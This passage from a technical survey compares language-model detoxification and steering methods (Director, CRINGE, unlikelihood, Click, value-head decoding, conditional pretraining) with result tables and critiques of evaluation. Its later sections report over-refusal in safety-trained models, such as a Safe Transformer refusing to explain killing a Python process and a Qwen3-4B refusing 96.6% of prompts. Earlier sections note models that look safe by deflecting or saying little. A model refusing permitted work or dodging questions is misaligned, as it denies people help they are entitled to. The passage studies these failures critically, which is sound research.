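Every method reduced contradictions a lot, so the choice of method mattered less. Director's acceptable-output rate was only 0.6 percentage points above PACER's, and PACER had a slightly higher F1. Director's main advantage in this test was speed. Director's acceptable-output rate had been about 97% on the validation prompts, but Arora and colleagues used those prompts to choose its settings, so the lower test figures are more reliable. F1 was higher than in the toxicity test for all the methods because the original model had also trained on a collection of dialogue datasets that included ConvAI2.

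Neither paper reports human ratings for contradiction, which is unfortunate because a model can avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. Adolphs and colleagues give an example in which one speaker can't wait to gamble on a trip to Las Vegas and the other hopes he won't come home broke. Replying as the gambler, the original model said it didn't really gamble much, a clear contradiction. The CRINGE model replied "That's a good way to look at it!" and asked what the other person did in their free time, which is consistent with the earlier messages but would fit almost any conversation.

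### Repetition

For the repetition test, Arora and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, to write the next sentence of a passage by always choosing the most probable token. They compared Director with both forms of unlikelihood training and with n-gram blocking, which prevents any three-token sequence from being written twice.

| Method | Repeat Score@5 | Repeated three-token runs | F1 | Average length in tokens |
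|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 74.75 | 14.96 | 0.117 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 4.06 | 0.114 | 37.2 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 1.09 | 0.119 | 29.7 |
| Director | 20.50 | 1.48 | 0.115 | 30.3 |
| Director with a fixed length | 35.95 | 2.13 | 0.110 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 with blocking | 20.99 | 0.19 | 0.115 | 44.2 |

The table row for Director shows Director's lowest score, which came from labels that covered repeats of up to four tokens and gave longer repeats more weight. Sequence-level unlikelihood did better still and had a slightly higher F1, but it takes more compute because the model generates new text throughout training. Director needs generated text only once, before training starts.

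Part of Director's improvement came from its shorter outputs. When Arora and colleagues made it generate 52 tokens, its score rose from 20.50 to 35.95, still less than half of GPT-2's. At nearly the same length, repeated three-token runs fell from about 15 to about 2, so shorter output does not explain most of the reduction in long repeats. Results were similar in a test with a larger version of GPT-2, where both models generated exactly 60 tokens. Repeated three-token runs fell from 12.1 to 1.4, and F1 was 0.104 for both.

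Blocking matched Director's repetition score without any training, so it is unclear whether Director is worth training for this purpose. Arora and colleagues argue that blocking leaves repetition in a different form. In one of their examples, GPT-2 with blocking wrote that a Star Wars panel would be held at the San Diego Convention Center, and then that a similar panel would take place at the same location. The score counts only exact repeats, so it doesn't detect this kind of repetition or other faults that replace repetition. For example, given a news story headed "Canadian woman survives 3 days stranded in car", GPT-2 repeated the headline over and over, while Director wrote a fluent sentence that contradicted the headline by saying the woman had died.

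### CRINGE and unlikelihood on the same tests

Adolphs and colleagues repeated the toxicity and contradiction tests with the 400-million-parameter model and the same evaluation classifiers. They took the scores for reranking, FUDGE and PACER from Arora and colleagues but retrained Director themselves. They also measured toxicity with Perspective API, an online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw.

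| Method | Toxic prompts: acceptable | Toxic prompts: acceptable to Perspective | F1 | Contradiction: acceptable | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 59.4% | 77.2% | 0.159 | 79.3% | 0.180 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 0.165 | 92.3% | 0.180 |
| SCONES | 94.7% | 97.0% | 0.165 | 93.8% | 0.189 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.164 | 94.7% | 0.174 |
| Director with shared weights | 94.4% | – | 0.162 | 92.5% | 0.184 |
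| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 0.165 | 95.3% | 0.184 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.166 | 96.5% | 0.184 |

Unlikelihood was clearly weaker than the other trained methods on toxicity, though still much better than reranking. One round of CRINGE performed about as well as Director on both tests. The scores for what is nominally the same original language model differ by 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points between the two papers, so gaps of that size between methods, including those between SCONES, Director and one round of CRINGE, are not good evidence that one method is better.

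Director's rate on toxic prompts was 90.3% in the first paper, or 93.3% with label normalisation, and 95.2% in the second. Neither paper explains the difference, but several details of the training changed. Adolphs and colleagues used batches of 16 examples instead of 8 and tried training weights of 0.1, 1 and 3, while Arora and colleagues' chosen model had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 (their paper gives both). Adolphs and colleagues also describe the same base network as having two layers for the conversation and 22 for the reply, the reverse of the earlier description, which is probably a mistake in one of the papers.

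A change in the training data may matter more. In the first paper's toxicity test, Director's language-modelling head learned only from Reddit. Adolphs and colleagues describe a head that learns from the desirable sequences, which would include the messages people had labelled safe. That training would have made the head more polite even without the classifier head's influence.

### When the same classifier labels and judges

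The 99.9% for iterated CRINGE needs more caution than the other figures, because the classifier that judged the final model also labelled its second-round training data. The human ratings of Director show that people can find many more unsafe replies than this classifier does. Adolphs and colleagues report no human ratings, so nobody knows how many of the iterated model's replies people would reject.

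The check with Perspective partly answers this concern. Iterated CRINGE also did very well there, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one classifier. But it no longer had a clear advantage over Director, which scored higher on the test prompts, at 100.0%, and lower on the validation prompts, at 97.7% against 99.6% for iterated CRINGE. Both methods score so close to the maximum that Perspective can't reliably rank them.

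Perspective also misses many unsafe messages. Adolphs and colleagues used it as part of a set of safety tests from *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), which count a reply as toxic if Perspective scores it above 0.5. That paper also tried Perspective on 500 messages from conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot, and it flagged only 35% of the messages that annotators had labelled unsafe. The paper calls its tests "gameable" and intends them only for a first impression.

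Perspective is also not entirely independent of the training data. It grew out of the collaboration with Wikimedia that also produced Wulczyn and colleagues' labelled Wikipedia comments, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The models in these tests learned from comments of the same kind. Agreement between Perspective and the other classifier is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two systems with unrelated origins would be.

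Researchers can't compare the Perspective results directly with more recent ones either, because Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing each change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a related benchmark changed. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the rescoring.

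Even with a stable classifier, the last few percentage points may mean little. Welbl and colleagues found false alarms after strong detoxification, so they were unsure whether lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers. The same doubt applies to the step from about 95% to 99.9%, although, judging by the human ratings, this classifier's bigger problem is missing unsafe replies.

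### Learning from users' feedback

In their third test, Adolphs and colleagues used the FITS conversations, in which people rated a web-searching bot's replies. They trained BlenderBot 2, a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, on these ratings and measured F1 against human-written replies. Part of the test data covers topics absent from the training data.

| Method | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics | Perplexity, new topics |
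|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 alone | 0.147 | 0.153 | 9.3 |
| Reranking | 0.158 | 0.163 | – |
| Director | 0.167 | 0.171 | 8.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.168 | 0.185 | 9.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 0.175 | 0.184 | 9.6 |
| CRINGE, iterated | 0.180 | 0.178 | 11.6 |

A second round of CRINGE improved F1 on familiar topics but lowered it slightly on new ones, from 0.184 to 0.178. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted, learning details of the training topics that don't apply elsewhere. The perplexity figures support this, rising in the second round from 9.6 to 11.6 on new topics but only from 9.3 to 10.1 on familiar ones. The 11.6 is well above the perplexity of BlenderBot 2 without this training. Unlikelihood, the weakest of the trained methods on toxicity, did as well as any on new topics.

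F1 is more informative here than in small talk, because a useful answer often has to include particular words. When a user asked for the best studio monitors, both CRINGE models named the Yamaha HS8, the first item on the human's list, while the original BlenderBot 2 asked what type of music the user liked. But word overlap doesn't measure whether an answer is right. When asked for a good destination that few people visit, the iterated model recommended Rome, London and Venice. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* also had people talk to its finished models, and a similar test would have been useful here.

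### A test by another research group

The papers by Arora and colleagues and by Adolphs and colleagues share several authors, and each group found that its own new method performed best. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) made an outside comparison in *Click*, though they too were introducing a method. Their method has the model write several replies to each prompt and trains it to give toxic replies a lower probability than safe ones, comparing whole replies instead of single tokens.

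They started from a BlenderBot model of about the same size and used prompts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Each trained model wrote 25 replies per prompt by random sampling, and a classifier checked whether any were toxic. The last column shows how many different pairs of adjacent words the 25 replies contained, relative to their length.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 | Distinct word pairs |
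|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on safe replies only | 45.0% | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 43.7% | 0.42 |
| GeDi | 18.7% | 0.14 |
| Director | 16.4% | 0.26 |
| Click | 8.4% | 0.49 |

The first row is a control that Adolphs and colleagues do not report. Some of the improvement in their unlikelihood and CRINGE models may have come from the polite examples alone. In this test, the penalties added almost nothing to the effect of those examples. Director did much better and slightly outperformed GeDi, the efficient method missing from Arora and colleagues' own tables.

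The result for CRINGE is so far from the 94.5% Adolphs and colleagues measured that the set-up must account for much of the difference. Zheng and colleagues sampled 25 replies at random, which gave the model 25 chances to write something toxic, whereas Adolphs and colleagues used beam search and checked one reply. Zheng and colleagues also tried only training weights between 0.1 and 0.3 for CRINGE, while Adolphs and colleagues tried none below 0.5, so the penalty may have been too weak. Still, the comparison suggests that CRINGE's good results depend on its settings more than the original paper implies.

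Director's replies were low in toxicity but also less varied, with about a third fewer distinct word pairs than those of a model trained in the ordinary way on safe replies. GeDi's had even fewer. The training data probably encourages this lack of variety. In the dataset's conversations, the bot sometimes deflects a difficult message with "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and a random topic. Several of the trained models gave this reply in Zheng and colleagues' examples, including the one trained only on safe replies. If annotators label such deflections safe, a model can produce replies that count as safe by changing the subject.

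Human comparisons of single replies may not reveal the problem. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators whether Click's or Director's reply was more relevant to the conversation. Each model won 21% of the time, and the rest were ties. The annotators saw one reply from each model at a time, so they couldn't notice how similar Director's replies to the same prompt were.

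## How the weight between the two objectives changes the result

Any method that combines two losses needs a setting for how much the labelled text counts. Director has three such settings, and Arora and colleagues use the symbol γ for two of them. A developer who applies a value of γ from their paper to the wrong setting will get a very different model.

### Training weight, batch share and decoding weight

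The training weight *w* multiplies the loss on labelled text, and therefore also the gradient that this loss sends into the core. The batch share *s* is the fraction of training steps that use labelled text. Together they determine the average gradient in the core:

(1 − *s*) × *g*(ordinary text) + *s* × *w* × *g*(labelled text)

In Director's toxicity experiment, Arora and colleagues gave labelled and ordinary examples equal shares, so the balance depended only on the training weight *w*. A weight of 0.1 with equal shares gives the same balance as a weight of 0.9 when one batch in ten is labelled.

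The two settings are still not interchangeable. With a small batch share, the model trains on few labelled examples, each with a large effect, which makes training noisier. With a large share, the model goes through a small labelled dataset many times and may memorise it.

The effect of the weight also depends on the optimiser. Arora and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The classifier head gets gradients only from labelled text. A training weight of 0.1 shrinks those gradients and Adam's divisor equally, so the head should learn about as fast as with a weight of 1. The core gets gradients from both losses, so the weight changes the balance between them. A low training weight can therefore reduce the classification loss's effect on the core without slowing the head.

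The decoding weight has no effect on gradients because it applies only after training. It changes how strongly the classifier's ratings affect the choice between two tokens *a* and *b*:

P(*a*) / P(*b*) = [P_LM(*a*) / P_LM(*b*)] × [rating(*a*) / rating(*b*)]^γ

The mix of labels within the labelled data also matters, because a classifier's estimates depend on how common each label is. Going from equal numbers to twice as many desirable examples should raise a borderline example's desirability rating from 0.5 to about 0.67. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes such a shift in a safety classifier, which accepted some borderline text it had previously flagged after the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples. However, the report gives the name "Strict" to a model trained with extra safe examples, even though this finding suggests that those examples would make it more lenient.

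### Director's sweep

Arora and colleagues varied both the training weight and the decoding weight in the toxicity experiment and plotted the acceptable-output rate against generation F1 on validation data. Low training weights combined with high decoding weights gave the safest models, but F1 fell steadily as the decoding weight rose. They chose a decoding weight of 5, which they considered very safe without losing too much quality. For the other two tests, they chose much lower decoding weights.

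| Test | Training weight | Decoding weight |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.1 or 0.2 | 5 |
| Contradiction | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Repetition | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The appendix gives 0.2 in a passage that includes label normalisation and 0.1 in one that doesn't mention it, so the two figures may belong to different versions of the model.

The classifier can reasonably have a small weight in training and a large one in generation, because the two weights do different things. The training weight would hardly matter if the core had unlimited capacity, since each head has its own loss and the model could minimise both. Raising it helps only if the classifier would otherwise be too weak, and does harm only if it makes the core worse at predicting text. The decoding weight changes the output even when both heads are perfect.

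Bayes' rule uses the classifier's probability once, which corresponds to a weight of 1. A weight of 5 raises that probability to the fifth power, so a rating of 0.9 becomes about 0.59. This is the probability that five independent judges would all accept the text if each accepted it with probability 0.9. A weight of 5 therefore selects for a stricter condition than "the text is desirable".

There is also a way to derive the rule in which 1 has no special status. In Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, the starting point is a trade-off between a safety score and closeness to the original model. If the score is the logarithm of Director's rating, the best next-token distribution *Q* is the one that maximises

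average log rating under *Q* − (1/γ) × KL(*Q* ‖ language model)

The solution is exactly Director's decoding rule. The penalty for moving away from the language model is one fifth as large at a weight of 5 as at a weight of 1. A developer who treats decoding this way can choose any weight, but loses the guarantee that a perfect classifier would leave the relative frequencies of desirable texts unchanged.

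The chosen weights fit the idea that a high exponent makes up for a poorly matched classifier. The best weight was close to 1 for repetition, where the classifier had learned from the model's own output, and 5 for toxicity, where the two heads had learned from quite different text. Three tests are too few to establish this pattern, especially as they differ in other ways.

A high weight also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if every score is wrong by at most η, the errors can move at most tanh(γη/2) of the probability between tokens, where γ is the weight. For Director, rating errors of about 10% correspond to an η of 0.1, so they could misplace up to 5% of the probability at a weight of 1 and up to 24% at a weight of 5. This can happen again at every token.

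### Interference in the shared core

Arora and colleagues noticed a slight rise in perplexity in some experiments, but they give no figures for it. They suggest that it might disappear in larger models.

In the FITS experiment by Adolphs and colleagues, BlenderBot 2 had an average perplexity of 10.0 on the data not used for training. Director had 9.4 with a separate classifier head and 11.8 when the two heads shared their weights. The difference between the two versions of Director is 0.23 in loss per token, which suggests that the two tasks interfere more when they share more of the network. However, the version with shared weights also had the higher F1, at 0.175 compared with 0.168. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a human's exact reply, and a model can get worse at this while its own most likely replies improve.

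A developer can prevent classifier training from interfering with language modelling by freezing the language model's weights. Arora and colleagues trained the language model first, then froze all its weights and trained only the classifier head, so the language-modelling head's perplexity could not change.

| Test | Language model alone | Frozen core | Updated core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts: acceptable | 60.7% | 77.5% | 90.3% |
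| Contradiction: acceptable | 77.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| Repeat Score@5 (lower is better) | 74.75 | 34.27 | 20.50 to 25.33 |

On toxic prompts, the version with a frozen core removed 43% of the unacceptable replies, and the jointly trained version removed 75%. Freezing also gave much worse results on repetition, but made almost no difference on contradictions. The contradiction model had already learned from dialogue similar to the labelled examples, so its core may have needed less adjustment. F1 on toxic prompts was nearly the same with a frozen core (0.157) as with an updated one (0.156), so freezing weakened the classifier without measurably improving quality.

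The classifier head in this test was a single matrix of weights, so it could use a distinction only if the core already represented it in a form that one matrix multiplication could pick out. Arora and colleagues mention that in preliminary experiments, adding layers to the head improved its accuracy but used more memory and slowed the model. The frozen-core result therefore shows that a very simple head on a 400-million-parameter model is too weak to detect toxicity well. A more powerful head or a larger core might do better.

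### Heads on larger frozen models

Einbinder and colleagues attached a small network, called a value head, to language models with about seven or eight billion parameters, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left the models unchanged. The value head takes the language model's vector as input and estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe. On Mistral-7B, it has three layers and about 34 million weights.

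To train it, they sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama-3.1-8B label each response as safe or unsafe. Generation then works as follows:

1. Draw a token from the language model.
2. Accept it if the estimated probability of a safe ending is at or above a threshold.
3. Otherwise, draw 39 more candidates and take the first that passes.
4. If none passes, take the candidate with the highest estimate.

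The threshold replaces the decoding weight. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, so the value head does not favour one acceptable token over another. An error in its estimate matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. The table compares this method with controlled decoding, which uses the same estimates but multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × estimate).

| Prompts from | Unsteered: harmless | Threshold: harmless | Controlled decoding: harmless |
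|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% |

The threshold removed between 46% and 73% of the harmful responses. Director removed 75% on toxic prompts with an updated core and 43% with a frozen one, so a frozen core seems to hurt less in these larger models. The comparison is rough because the prompts and judges differed.

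The advantage over controlled decoding is less convincing. In this comparison λ was only 0.2, so even a token certain to lead to a safe response gained at most 22% relative to one certain to lead to an unsafe response. By contrast, Einbinder and colleagues had set strict thresholds, which allowed changes to up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the responses that would have been safe anyway, in the order of the table. The judge was also the same Llama model that had labelled the training data, though the researchers agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples.

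Qwen3Guard-Stream is another recent system with classifier heads, but it monitors text from a different model instead of choosing tokens. Its heads are attached to the last layer of Qwen3 and rate each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team compared it with a version of Qwen3Guard that processes the complete response and generates its rating as text.

| Size of Qwen3Guard | F1 on English responses, token-level head | F1 on English responses, full-text version |
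|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| 4 billion | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| 8 billion | 81.1 | 83.9 |

The token-level head loses two to three points, which is not much for a system that must judge unfinished responses. In a separate test, in nearly 86% of cases, the first token it flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had picked. Its scores did not improve between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so a larger core does not always improve the head. The token-level head is weaker evidence about freezing than the value head, because the report describes how the team trained the heads but does not specify whether the core's weights changed too.

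Freezing a model's core doesn't protect it against poor labelled data. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier on the middle layers of a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model. The safe examples were ordinary instructions, and the unsafe ones were prompts that had elicited harmful responses. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the same sources. The researchers then trained the upper layers to refuse whenever the classifier labelled a prompt unsafe, and tested the model on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

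The model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts, up from 42.0% for the original, but answered only 32.8% of the safe ones, down from 94.8%. For example, it refused to explain how to "kill a Python process". When Feng and colleagues set the classifier's verdict to "safe", the model answered 95.2% of the safe prompts, so the classifier caused nearly all the unnecessary refusals. They blame these refusals on the narrow training data. Updating the core might not have helped, since the classifier already did its training task almost perfectly.

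The changes to the upper layers also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.1% to 24.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same helpful responses lowered it only to 33.6%. Freezing the core while training a classifier avoids interference at that stage, but later training the model to act on the classifier can still cause it.

### The weight on a penalty

The training weight α has a more direct effect in CRINGE and unlikelihood training than in Director, because the penalty and the language-modelling loss act on the same output probabilities. Changing α therefore changes which probabilities are best, even for a model with unlimited capacity.

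A small calculation shows how. Suppose a word follows a certain context with frequency *q* in ordinary text. Suppose also that for every time this context occurs in ordinary text, it occurs *r* times in undesirable text followed by that word. With the unlikelihood loss, the average loss per ordinary occurrence is lowest when the model gives the word the probability

*p* = *q* / (1 + α*r*)

If an insult never follows the context in ordinary text, *q* is zero and the best probability is zero for any positive α. A larger weight only makes the model reach zero faster. For a harmless word that occurs in both kinds of text, a larger weight keeps lowering the best probability. The table shows this for a word such as "is" that follows the context half the time in ordinary text, with *r* equal to 1. The perplexity is for this position in ordinary text and treats all other words as a single alternative.

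| Training weight α | Best probability of "is" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.31 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 3.62 |

A small weight on the labelled sequences does almost no harm, but a large one makes the model avoid words that are needed in ordinary sentences. It substitutes other words, so the text becomes less natural. The CRINGE loss gives the same result when there are only two possible tokens, because it then equals the unlikelihood loss. With more tokens the numbers differ, but the two objectives still conflict over words that appear in both ordinary text and undesirable sequences.

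In the toxicity and contradiction experiments, Adolphs and colleagues set the weight α to 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 for CRINGE and to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 for unlikelihood. For FITS they used only 0.5 for CRINGE. They observe that removing faults such as contradictions can lower F1 on other dialogue, and that a developer can control this trade-off through α or the number of training rounds. They don't report how the results changed with α, so their experiments can't show at what weight fluency begins to suffer.

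In Arora and colleagues' repetition experiment, the best token-level unlikelihood model had a weight of 0.25. For the sequence-level form, they instead adjusted the share of batches that received the penalty, and the best model applied it in 10% of batches. Other researchers needed far smaller weights, such as the 0.0001 that Mu and colleagues used for wrong maths solutions.

These values can't be compared directly because the effect of a weight depends on how many tokens the penalty covers, how often those tokens occur in good text, and whether the software sums or averages the loss over tokens. A weight of 1 also doesn't give the two losses equal influence, because the unlikelihood loss has a very small gradient for tokens that are already improbable, whereas the language-modelling loss has its largest gradient for them.

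### Conflicting gradients

Interference between the two objectives appears during training as conflicting gradients. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on ordinary text and *h* the gradient of the loss on labelled text. If *g* · *h* is negative, a small gradient step on one loss raises the other.

Two recent papers deal with this problem when developers fine-tune a language model on a user's data and want to keep it safe. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the part of the user's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. With *g* now standing for the user's data and *h* for safety, the corrected gradient is

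*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *h* / |*h*|²) × *h*

The training step then uses *g*′ + ρ*h*, where ρ is the weight on the safety gradient. If the two gradients don't conflict, *g* stays unchanged. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps and corrects one of the two gradients at random, so that the correction doesn't always favour the same objective.

The correction amounts to an automatic training weight. Substituting *g*′ into the sum gives

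*g* + (ρ + |*g* · *h*| / |*h*|²) × *h*

This is the ordinary weighted sum, except that the weight on the safety loss rises with the degree of conflict. If the developer corrects *h* instead, the weight on the user's data rises in the same way. The developer still has to choose either ρ or a rule for which gradient to correct.

The correction also doesn't guarantee progress on both objectives. Suppose that *g* is (1, 0), *h* is (−2, 1) and ρ is 1. The plain sum is (−1, 1), and following it raises the loss on the user's data, because its dot product with *g* is −1. The corrected sum is (−1.8, 1.4), which raises that loss even faster. The correction does stop the two gradients from opposing each other, as *NeuronGuard* says, but one of them is then no longer the gradient of the original loss.

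Frequent conflict between the gradients doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. At the minimum of a weighted sum, the two terms cancel, so *g* equals −*wh* and the gradients point in opposite directions. Unless a model can satisfy both objectives completely, conflict should therefore become more common as training approaches the best compromise. It matters more whether that compromise is acceptable, which the gradients don't show.

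Applying this method to Director would also require changing its training, because the correction needs both gradients at once and Director's alternating batches produce only one at a time. Storing the second set of gradients, which covers the whole core, would take extra memory.

### Choosing the weights from a plot

None of these results gives a value that a developer can safely copy. Arora and colleagues chose their settings by plotting many versions of each model, with the acceptable-output rate on one axis and F1 on the other. A more careful version of that procedure would be:

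1. Choose a measure of quality and decide how large a drop is tolerable before looking at any results.
2. Train several models with training weights about a factor of three apart, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and keep the batch share fixed.
3. Add a model with no second loss as a baseline. For a penalty, this means training on ordinary and desirable text only. For Director, a frozen core with a trained classifier head is the more useful baseline.
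4. If the method has a decoding weight, generate replies to held-out prompts at several values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 5. This needs no further training.
5. Plot quality against the rate of unwanted output, with one point for each combination.
6. Discard every point that another point beats on both measures.
7. Of those that remain within the tolerated drop in quality, choose the one with the least unwanted output.
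8. Test that model on new prompts and have people rate its replies.

The last step matters because the setting that scores best among many does so partly by luck. If each setting is tested on 500 prompts and about 90% of outputs are acceptable, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. A smaller difference between neighbouring settings is not a reason to prefer one of them.

The quality measure also has to detect when a model has become safe but useless. Using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that depended only on safety. In the mode without lengthy reasoning, a separate safety classifier then rated 100% of the model's responses safe, but the model's refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. Its scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point,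 so it would have looked nearly perfect on a plot that used any of them to measure quality. A reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals gave a safety rate of 98.1% and a refusal rate of 5.3%.

Generation F1 on friendly conversation has a similar weakness. A developer should therefore measure helpfulness separately on harmless prompts, including ones that only sound dangerous, and on prompts that the original model already answered acceptably. Einbinder and colleagues plotted safe and unsafe responses separately and found that the competing methods made already safe responses less helpful.

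They also offer a way to set the threshold without judging quality. For each safe response in a held-out set, they record the value head's lowest estimate at any point. They then pick the highest threshold that would interfere with no more than a chosen share of these responses. With 860 safe responses and a limit of 5%, at most 42 may fall below the threshold. The limit holds on average for new safe responses, even if the value head is inaccurate, as long as the new prompts resemble the held-out ones. A poor value head leads to a lower threshold and less protection.

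Director has no threshold, but a developer could make a similar count. Using greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, the developer would generate replies at a decoding weight of zero, keep the acceptable ones, and count how many change at each higher weight. A weight that changes most of these acceptable replies is probably too high, even if F1 barely changes.

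## Using labels from the start of pretraining

Director and the CRINGE loss correct a model that has already learned to imitate a lot of undesirable text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels work better when the model has them from its first training step. They trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from random weights on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that scaling research recommended for a model of that size. They did this for three tasks, each with a program that scored every sentence or line of code, giving higher scores to worse text.

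| Task | Training text | Scorer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open text collection | Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments | Probability that the sentence is toxic |
| Personal information | As for toxicity | Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with name recognition | Items found per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a style checker | Violations of PEP 8, Python's style guide, per character |

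The second scorer counts phone numbers, email addresses, and any person, place or organisation it detects, so even a sentence about the mayor of Paris scores badly. A model can lower its score by mentioning fewer names of any kind, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model protects privacy better.

### How each objective treats the same document

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Suppose a document *x* consists of the sentences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ.

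Filtering uses the ordinary loss but skips bad documents:

L = −log P(*x*) if the average score of the sentences is below a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise

Conditional training puts a control token *c*ᵢ in front of each sentence, "good" if the sentence's score is at or below a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the longer text:

L = −log P(*c*₁, *x*₁, *c*₂, *x*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *x*ₙ)

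Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good sentences and the unlikelihood loss on bad ones:

L = −Σ log P(good sentence | earlier text) − α × Σ log(1 − P(token of a bad sentence | earlier text))

The other two objectives keep every sentence but give worse ones less weight. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by exp(−score/β), where β is a setting. Advantage-weighted regression uses exp((expected score − actual score)/β), so a sentence gets more weight if it is better than expected. The expected score comes from a second output layer on the shared core, trained alongside the language model much as Director's classifier head is. This layer is used only to set weights during training.

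The table applies these rules to a short document with invented toxicity scores. It uses Korbak and colleagues' settings for toxicity: a threshold of 0.00056 for conditional training, a threshold of 0.00078 for filtering and unlikelihood, and a β of 1.

| Objective | "The bus was late again." (0.0004) | "We waited in the rain." (0.0010) | "The driver is an idiot." (0.9500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Imitate | Imitate | Imitate |
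| Filtering | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Conditional training | Imitate after "good" | Imitate after "bad" | Imitate after "bad" |
| Unlikelihood | Imitate | Penalise every token | Penalise every token |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate, weight 1.00 | Imitate, weight 1.00 | Imitate, weight 0.39 |

The thresholds are so strict that a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic counts as bad. In a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, Korbak and colleagues explained that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" token, so "bad" mostly means "not among the safest". Conditional training can work with such strict thresholds because the model still learns to write the harmless sentence about the rain, whereas under unlikelihood training it learns to avoid each word of that sentence.

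Reward-weighted regression has the opposite problem. With β at 1, every sentence has a weight of at least 0.37 out of a maximum of 1, so the model still learns to imitate even the worst insults.

### What the control tokens do

CTRL, a language model from 2019, had already used control tokens to name a text's source, such as Wikipedia. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) trained GPT-2 further on documents with "toxic" and "non-toxic" tokens. Both projects labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that one token per sentence worked substantially better.

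Since the control tokens are part of the text, the model learns to predict them too. Before each sentence, it estimates how likely the sentence is to be "good", and after a "good" token it learns what a good sentence looks like. To generate desirable text, a program places the "good" token at the start and lets the model continue. In the toxicity and personal-information tasks, the program prevents the model from generating either control token after that. In the Python task, it lets the model write the "good" token before each new line and deletes those tokens afterwards.

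Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, relates this to Bayes' rule, in the form that Director also uses:

P(text | good) ∝ P(text) × P(good | text)

Conditional training learns the left side directly instead of multiplying the two factors on the right, so standard text-generation software works almost unchanged. However, it has no decoding weight to raise after training. A developer who wants stricter output has to change the threshold and retrain, or compare the model's predictions under the two tokens, as GeDi does.

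### Scores and capabilities

Each finished model wrote 4,096 texts without a prompt, and the scorer used in training rated them. To measure capability, Korbak and colleagues took texts written by GPT-3, a far larger model, and computed how much less probable they were under each finished model than under GPT-3. This measure, an estimate of the KL divergence, favours models trained in the ordinary way, because GPT-3 was trained that way too.

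The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. If every text were either certainly toxic or certainly harmless, about 58 of the 4,096 texts would be toxic after ordinary training and four or five after conditional training. The conditionally trained model doesn't follow its label perfectly, since 0.0011 is about twice the highest score a "good" sentence could have in training.

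Of the five alternatives, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence from GPT-3. On the other two tasks, personal information and Python, none of the others beat it on both measures. Filtering always came first or second in reducing undesirable text, and it produced fewer Python violations than conditional training. But it lost the most capability on personal information and Python. Korbak and colleagues kept the best quarter of the documents and trained on them about four times, so the model learned from far less varied text. Unlikelihood worked well on toxicity but achieved little on the other two tasks, and the two reward-weighted methods reduced undesirable text only slightly on all three.

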